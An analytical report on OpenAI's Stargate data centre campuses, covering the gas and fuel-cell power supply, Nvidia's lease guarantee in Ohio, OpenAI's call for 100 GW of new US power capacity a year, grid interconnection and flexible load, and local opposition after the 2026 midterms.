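Altman correctly told Musk that work on the first site was already under way. Crusoe, the company that built the campus, began clearing land around the end of May 2024, almost eight months before Stargate was announced. Oracle owns the chips at the site, and OpenAI says it trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

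Abilene is one of the largest individual sites in the world. By late November, Epoch AI estimated the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW. If April's total excludes the Ohio contract, OpenAI has signed for roughly as much capacity as all 99 have today.

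OpenAI uses Abilene's 824 MW and also rents compute from Microsoft and CoreWeave. In its April survey of seven US Stargate sites, Epoch AI found construction or land clearing at all of them, but operating capacity only at Abilene. Developers were due to hand over the first buildings in Milam and Shackelford Counties, Texas, in late 2026. It is unclear whether either site has started running AI.

### Engines in Texas, a missing pipeline in New Mexico

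Abilene's first two buildings could draw on a 200 MW substation that predated Stargate. The rest of the campus needed more power, so Crusoe installed ten gas turbines on site. A new 1 GW substation looked complete in satellite images by July 2026. The later Stargate sites are bigger, and several have no comparable existing grid connection.

The campus in Shackelford County, near Abilene, will generate its own power. Vantage Data Centers is constructing ten buildings there with 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the campus will need about 2 GW in total because cooling takes a lot of power in the Texas heat. On 19 November 2026, the campus's power supplier, VoltaGrid, received a permit for 620 gas engines with a total nameplate capacity of 2,582 MW, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). That exceeds the expected load by more than a quarter, a margin the site needs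 to cover breakdowns and maintenance because it has no grid backup.

VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. VoltaGrid could not get the larger permit sooner because Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a pause on data centre permits in September. Regulators resumed approvals in mid-November, after Abbott lost his bid for re-election (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised her own pause but says she cannot stop data centres that already have permits. The two-month delay probably did little harm at Shackelford, since 709 MW is enough for the first few buildings.

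Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is to run on 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres and their power supply, found no public plan to connect the campus to the grid. The site therefore depends on gas for all its power, and it needs a pipeline of about 27 kilometres to get it.

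The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in July 2026 that the lack of a pipeline could delay the project by one or two years. *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), an account of that analysis by the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that the connection point lies on state land and that New Mexico had refused access twice. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had applied for fast-track federal approval, but objections ruled that out in May, and a full review takes 18 to 24 months. Transwestern then conceded that the project did not qualify for an exemption from federal review. A landowner on one alternative route refused permission.

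Trucks could bring liquefied gas in the meantime, but 100 MW would take about 55 tankers a day, and the full campus would take around 1,350. SemiAnalysis thought trucking could support 100 to 200 MW at best.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, last updated on 31 July, still projected 1,750 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2028, a year later than the date in a construction filing. Even with the extra year, a two-year review starting in the summer of 2026 would leave only a few months to lay the gas pipe and start up the fuel cells, so the buildings could easily be ready before the gas supply.

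### Ohio's 8 GW

The largest contract is for a campus called PORTS-Pike, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) announced on 17 August that it would take about 8 GW of IT capacity there, nearly ten times Abilene's. It expects the first 800 MW in 2028, delivered largely over the utility AEP's existing lines, and expects construction to continue through 2032. The remaining capacity needs new power plants and transmission lines.

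The developer, SB Energy, and its owner, SoftBank, plan to build at least 10 GW of new generation for the site, according to Nvidia (2026). Epoch AI finds that cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50% to a data centre's IT capacity, so the site's 8 GW of computers would need between 9.6 and 12 GW in total. Ten gigawatts would leave little or no spare capacity, and no power plant runs all the time, so the campus will have to draw on the grid when plants are down or demand peaks.

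About 9.2 GW of the new generation would come from natural gas. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the gas plant now awaiting approval would supply only up to about 2 GW, with construction starting in early 2027 and the first units running from the third quarter of 2028. Ohio's siting board must approve both the plant and a new high-voltage line of roughly 50 miles. In July, the state's environmental regulator asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species before it would continue reviewing a water filing.

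Nvidia expects the first 4.25 GW of IT capacity to enter service between 2028 and 2030. Existing lines can support 0.8 GW of that. At the project's ratio of 10 GW of generation for every 8 GW of IT capacity, the other 3.45 GW would need about 4.3 GW of generation, more than twice the output of the first plant. Unless the grid can supply the difference, SB Energy has to get at least one more plant of similar size approved and running by 2030.

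### Who pays for Ohio

SB Energy estimates that the gas plants will cost $33 billion and the transmission lines $4.2 billion, and the data centre buildings come on top. OpenAI could not easily borrow on that scale, and elsewhere its partners have done the borrowing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) found that OpenAI had little debt of its own and had not yet drawn on its $4 billion credit line. In Ohio the arrangement works as follows:

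1. SB Energy raises the money, then builds, owns and operates the campus.
2. OpenAI leases the capacity for 20 years. It pays nothing until SB Energy completes a block of capacity, and then pays only for that block.
3. Nvidia supplies all the AI chips and invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It also guarantees part of OpenAI's lease and power payments on the first 4.25 GW, with an option to do the same for the remaining 3.75 GW.
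4. If OpenAI stops paying, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, SB Energy looks for another tenant or a buyer. Nvidia covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum and whatever the new lease or sale brings in, up to $105 billion in total.
5. OpenAI must then repay Nvidia.

Suppose the guaranteed minimum for one block is $10 billion and a new tenant's lease is worth $6 billion. Nvidia would pay SB Energy the $4 billion difference and could claim it back from OpenAI, but might recover very little if OpenAI were insolvent.

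The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee, and Nvidia will pay nothing if OpenAI keeps up with the rent. In return, Nvidia gets a site reserved for its products. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of chips installed there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. It also rejects the charge of circular financing on the grounds that OpenAI will pay the lease.

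That answer is partly fair, since Nvidia is not giving OpenAI cash to spend on chips, but it does less to settle the worry about risk. The event most likely to trigger the guarantee is a collapse in demand for AI, when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips and other tenants would be hard to find. Investors seem to have recognized this. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during one day in July, when reports put the possible guarantee at $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

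The guarantee protects SB Energy's lenders much less against the risk of late power. Nvidia says its guarantee takes effect in phases, as each data centre enters service. OpenAI's rent also starts only when capacity is completed. If the buildings are ready but the power plants are two years late, neither company owes anything on the idle space under the terms they have described, and SB Energy has to carry its debts without that income.

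### Can money buy past the limits?

OpenAI said in November 2025 that a shortage of compute was the biggest constraint on its growth. Stargate's record so far supports two readings of how far spending can fix that shortage.

The optimistic reading is that developers with enough money can get around each bottleneck. Crusoe bought gas turbines derived from aircraft engines instead of waiting seven years, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines for Shackelford County. These choices cost more than a grid connection, but Abilene went from bare land to its first working building in about 16 months. It then roughly quadrupled its capacity in the first ten months of 2026.

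The pessimistic reading is that contracts have run ahead of the power needed to fulfil them. Some gap is normal, because nobody builds a gigawatt campus without a customer, and the 2029 deadline is still years away, but the required pace is a problem. Epoch AI projected in April that the seven US sites would pass 9 GW by 2029, counting overhead. To go from Abilene's 1.2 GW to 9 GW by the end of 2028, OpenAI's partners would have to add about 300 MW a month. Abilene added about 90 MW a month in 2026 on the same measure. Six sites building in parallel could manage that, but New Mexico accounts for more than a quarter of the missing capacity.

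OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but pulled out, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), summarising a review by Data Center Knowledge, attributes the decision to financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts. A lack of power probably wasn't the reason, since Microsoft then took a 900 MW site next door. The same review cites analysts at Synergy Research Group, who think that building gigawatt campuses is now routine and that financing becomes the main challenge once a site has secure power.

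Several Stargate sites do not have secure power yet, and the obstacles are increasingly ones that money cannot remove quickly. Developers in Texas paid extra for engines that arrived sooner, but spending more will not get New Mexico's permission for a pipeline to cross state land or shorten a federal review. The optimistic reading fits Texas, where gas was nearby and the state was mostly willing. In New Mexico, and in Ohio beyond the first 800 MW, contracts have been signed but the power is not yet secure.

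## OpenAI's request for 100 gigawatts of new US power capacity a year

Several Stargate sites have contracts but no secure power, and OpenAI has asked the federal government to tackle that problem nationally. In October 2025 it proposed a target of 100 GW of new US power capacity a year, about twice what the country was adding at the time.

### The blueprint and the letter

OpenAI began making this case in a September 2025 policy blueprint, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). It used the term "electron gap" for China's lead over the US in adding power capacity, but did not yet propose a target. The target came on 27 October, in a letter to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, signed the letter, not Altman. Lehane (2025) argued as follows:

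1. China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024, while the US added 51 GW.
2. AI needs so much electricity that limits on US generation threaten the country's lead in AI.
3. The US should therefore build 100 GW a year, which would supply AI, meet other demand and replace retiring plants.

Between them, the two documents asked the government for:

- faster environmental permits and faster interconnection, the approval and equipment needed to join a power plant or a large user to the grid
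- loans and grants for transmission lines, and more federal power to override states that block them
- a wider tax credit for chip factories that would also cover transformers, AI servers and AI data centres
- a national reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials
- priority access to gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment under the Defense Production Act
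- loan guarantees to help AI companies buy US-made chips.

Most of these measures would cut OpenAI's costs or shorten its waits, and the company supplied some of the evidence for them. An analysis it commissioned found that its US building plans would need about 20% of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades, such as specialised electricians, over five years. Lehane used this finding to argue for more training, but it also casts doubt on the target, because doubling power plant construction would require many of the same workers.

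### The dispute over loan guarantees

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. Taxpayers would repay lenders if an AI company defaulted, so lenders would accept lower interest rates. Friar withdrew the word within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

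Altman replied on X that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the US.

That is hard to reconcile with the September blueprint, in which OpenAI supported guarantees that would reduce "financing costs for AI companies procuring high-cost chips". Guarantees for chip purchases would protect lenders if a customer such as OpenAI failed, rather than if a fab failed. Chips and servers also make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so guaranteeing their purchase would come close to guaranteeing the data centre itself.

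### How large is the electron gap?

China and the United States both added more solar than any other type of capacity in 2024, so their new plants produce far less electricity than they would if they ran constantly at nameplate capacity. China added 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind, according to official statistics. Enerdata, an energy research firm, puts new US utility-scale solar at 30.8 GW.

Multiplying each source by its capacity factor gives its average output. The estimates below use these factors, which are close to recent performance in each country:

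- China: solar 14%, wind 24%, coal and gas 50%, hydropower 38%, nuclear 88%
- United States: solar 25%, wind 34%, gas 60%, nuclear 92%

| Source | China, GW added | China, average GW | US, GW added | US, average GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Wind | 80 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| Coal, gas and other | 54 | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Hydropower | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Batteries | Not in total | 0 | 10 | 0 |
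| Total | 429 | 91 | 51 | 13 |

The smaller US entries are approximate, and "coal, gas and other" is the 51 GW total minus the other sources. China's hydropower includes about 8 GW of pumped storage, which stores electricity and so adds nothing to average output.

The gap between China and the US shrinks from 378 GW of nameplate capacity to about 78 GW of average output. But China's figure is still about 7 times the US figure, down from about 8.4 times, so OpenAI's comparison largely holds.

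The nameplate comparison slightly understates China's lead, because the US total includes about 10 GW of batteries and the Chinese total excludes them. The research group Ember, cited by Utility Dive, found that China added more battery capacity in 2024 than the US and the EU combined.

In the blueprint, OpenAI said the gap was most striking in advanced technologies and pointed to 33 reactors under construction in China and none in the US. Utility Dive gives a lower count for China of 28 reactors, with a combined capacity of 30 GW. Together, these would produce about 26 GW on average, two thirds of the output from the solar capacity China added in 2024.

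OpenAI was less careful with its 12% figure for the US. The blueprint presents it as the US share of global electricity growth, but *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the letter, describes 51 GW as "roughly one-eighth of China's increase". Only the second description fits the capacity figures. If 51 GW were 12% of the world's additions, the world would have added 425 GW, less than China added alone.

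Lehane's argument is weaker where it moves from electricity to AI. China's electricity consumption rose by roughly 70 GW on average in 2024, so most of the new output went to factories, air conditioning, electric vehicles and other ordinary uses. Chinese AI companies have also struggled to get advanced chips because of US export controls, and more power plants do not fix that. China's record is good evidence that a country can build much faster than the US does, but it does little to show that the US must match that pace to stay ahead in AI.

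### A gigawatt every week

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of 23 September 2025, Altman wrote that he wanted to create a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He expected this to take years and wanted to build much of the infrastructure in the US. A gigawatt a week is 52 GW a year. This does not fit comfortably within Lehane's 100 GW, because most new power plants do not run day and night as data centres do.

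For 2026, US developers planned a mix of 51% solar, 28% batteries and 14% wind, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. If the remaining 7% is mostly gas, 100 GW in that mix would produce:

- solar: 51 GW × 25% ≈ 13 GW
- wind: 14 GW × 34% ≈ 5 GW
- gas and other: 7 GW × 60% ≈ 4 GW
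- batteries: 0 GW
- total: about 22 GW on average

That would power less than half of a year's output from Altman's factory, even if no one else used any of the electricity. Gas would come closer. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County has about 1.3 GW of gas engines for each gigawatt of expected load. At that ratio, adding 52 GW of AI infrastructure a year would require about 67 GW of new gas capacity a year. US developers planned to add 6.3 GW of gas in 2026.

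The 100 GW target looks more sensible against forecasts for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* cites a BloombergNEF projection that US data centre capacity will exceed 100 GW by 2030. Even if companies built 100 GW from nothing over five years, they would add 20 GW a year, close to the 22 GW above. But that would leave very little for the other demand and retiring plants that Lehane also wanted the target to cover.

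Lehane did not say which kinds of power plant should make up the 100 GW. Latitude Media, an energy news site, concluded that renewables would inevitably dominate, with some gas, because solar and batteries are quick to build and the wait for gas turbines is growing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects that adding nameplate capacity is not enough, since data centres need electricity on demand. This is a strong objection to solar alone, and adding batteries only partly answers it, because they can cover an evening but a week of cloud would still require other plants.

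### Is the shortage in the grid?

A rival explanation is that the US has enough electricity but cannot deliver it where and when data centres need it. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, an article in Works in Progress magazine, Gillett (2026) blamed the interconnection process. Before a power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power and whether the grid needs upgrades. Most operators handle applications in order of arrival, so valuable projects wait behind less important ones. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. If Gillett is right, a target for new plants would do little by itself, because those plants would join the same queue.

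The US has spare generating capacity most of the time because utilities build for the hours of highest demand. National demand peaked at about 760 GW in July 2025 but averages less than 500 GW. A data centre that can cut its draw during peak hours, known as a flexible load, can use the spare capacity the rest of the year.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing system could serve 76 GW of new load if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, or 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%. They did not model bottlenecks on local transmission lines, so the real potential is probably lower.

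Flexibility costs money because idle chips earn nothing, and chips cost far more than the electricity they use. A small discount on power would not persuade many operators to be flexible, but an earlier connection might. A campus that opens a year sooner by giving up 1% of its computing for a decade loses about five weeks of computing in total and gains almost a year.

OpenAI agrees with much of this. Lehane asked federal regulators to speed up interconnection for large users that can cut their consumption. He praised the Texas grid's "Connect and Manage" model, which lets projects connect before transmission upgrades are finished if they can cut back when the grid nears its limits. He also complained that a Midwestern transmission line took 13 years to complete.

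The remaining disagreement is about how long better use of the grid could meet AI's demand for power. The 98 GW that Duke estimated is a one-time gain. AI would use it up in under two years at Altman's 52 GW a year, or in almost five years at 20 GW a year. Gillett's diagnosis therefore seems right for the next few years, but OpenAI's case for new plants becomes stronger the longer AI keeps growing.

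### Flexible load in practice

So far, the public evidence that AI data centres can be flexible in their power use comes from small tests. NVIDIA, which has an interest in easier grid connections, reports in *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* that the startup Emerald AI and its partners cut the power use of 256 GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25% for three hours while maintaining service quality. At 1.4 kW per GPU, the whole cluster would draw about 0.36 MW.

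OpenAI has also promised to allow power cuts at its planned data centre near Savannah, Georgia, which needs about 3,200 MW. Under a 25-year agreement, Georgia Power (2026) will be able to cut up to 1,000 MW of that when demand is high. This is 31% of the site's load, a larger share than in Phoenix, and more than 10,000 times as many megawatts. Training should make such a cut easier, since OpenAI can pause training runs without interrupting users.

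Environmental groups objected to the secrecy of the Georgia contract. In NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*, Hannah Baker of the Sierra Club said Georgia Power "cannot redact entire contracts". Kann and Swartz (2026) report in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that the state regulator's staff approved the deal in August 2026 but added protections for other customers and some transparency provisions.

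On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced it would seek similar arrangements elsewhere through its Grid Protectors Program. Geman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that the pledge covers US campuses that OpenAI directly develops. Partners developed or are developing many of the Stargate sites.

The federal government has moved in the direction OpenAI wanted. In October 2025, shortly before Lehane's letter, the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to take charge of connecting large users to the grid and write standard rules. That December, FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, to create new options for large users located beside power plants, including some for users willing to accept interruptions.

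### What the US has added since

US developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025 and planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to the EIA. Adding 86 GW would set a record and come close to OpenAI's target. But developers often fall short of their plans. In mid-2025 they expected to add 64 GW that year (EIA, *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from*, 2025), 11 GW more than they actually added. The same percentage shortfall would reduce the 2026 total to about 71 GW.

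Developers added 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil fuel plants in the first half of 2026, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026*, a summary of reporting by Inside Climate News. That is about 22 GW before counting wind and other sources, so most of the year's planned capacity was still due in the second half. Solar developers tend to finish projects late in the year. In 2025 they completed 12 GW in the first half and about 15 GW in the second.

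Batteries have grown fastest. The US had 55.7 GW of utility-scale batteries at the end of September 2026, up by 18.2 GW in twelve months, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). They help meet peak demand, when the grid is short of capacity, but do not replace the electricity that retired plants generated.

Retirements also offset much of the new capacity. Gas capacity grew by 5.7 GW in 2025, but coal shrank by 4.4 GW and oil by 0.6 GW, so fossil and nuclear capacity together rose by only 0.8 GW, according to Electrek (2026). Gas may make up a larger share of future additions. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) found that planned gas capacity is now comparable to planned solar and wind after adjusting for capacity factors, but warned that turbine shortages could delay the gas plants.

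If developers complete everything planned for 2026, the new capacity will produce about 19 GW on average, roughly 50% more than the capacity added in 2024. Measured by average output, the US is still adding far less than China did in 2024.

### Public opposition and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI argues for more capacity partly by promising households cheaper power, but many Americans expect data centres to raise their bills. *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) reported a poll in which more than 70% of respondents opposed having a data centre nearby, most often because of power prices. In Texas, Governor Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres in August 2026.

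About 40 localities voted on data centre measures in the midterm elections of 3 November. By the next morning, voters had passed about 28 measures, all restrictive, in 25 localities. In Hubbard, Ohio, 76% voted for a ban, and the mayor has since said that a proposed 300 MW project is dead. Perry, Ohio, instead required large developers that want tax breaks to post financial guarantees and limit noise.

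Gioino argues that voters wanted to limit construction rather than end it, because most of the bans apply only above a certain size. The limit in Sunbury, Ohio, is 25 MW, which allows a modest server farm but rules out a gigawatt campus.

OpenAI had tried to address the worry about bills in January 2026 by promising to pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site. Its partners are paying much of the cost. In Wisconsin, they are underwriting all of the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate, and in Michigan the project is financing new batteries. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details were still unclear.

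A large new user that pays for power lines and plants removes one cause of higher bills, but its demand can still raise the market price of electricity for everyone. Preventing that requires enough new supply or large cuts in consumption at peak times. The risk of higher prices is probably the best argument for something like Lehane's target, even if grid connections are the more urgent problem.

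OpenAI made further commitments on 5 November, two days after the midterms. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a National Community Compact and a policy blueprint for lawmakers. OpenAI pledged financial assurances to protect other customers if a project is late or cancelled, and it will stop using broad non-disclosure agreements with local officials, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. It also promised to publish construction plans and noise projections before building.

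The policy blueprint called on lawmakers to make developers cover their electricity costs and to limit non-disclosure agreements. It also proposed incentives for AI companies that use less power when the grid is strained. A legal requirement would be easier to enforce than a voluntary pledge, and it would bind OpenAI's competitors too.

According to Gioino, the pledge to pay for electricity and grid infrastructure covers campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates". That wording would exclude the company's largest contract, the 8 GW campus in Ohio, which SB Energy will own and operate. OpenAI told Fortune that the compact had been in preparation for months and mostly put existing promises in writing.

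The elections did not change OpenAI's plans to expand. Friar told CNBC on 6 November that the company would keep investing to meet customer demand, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). She said it would also keep building relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need".
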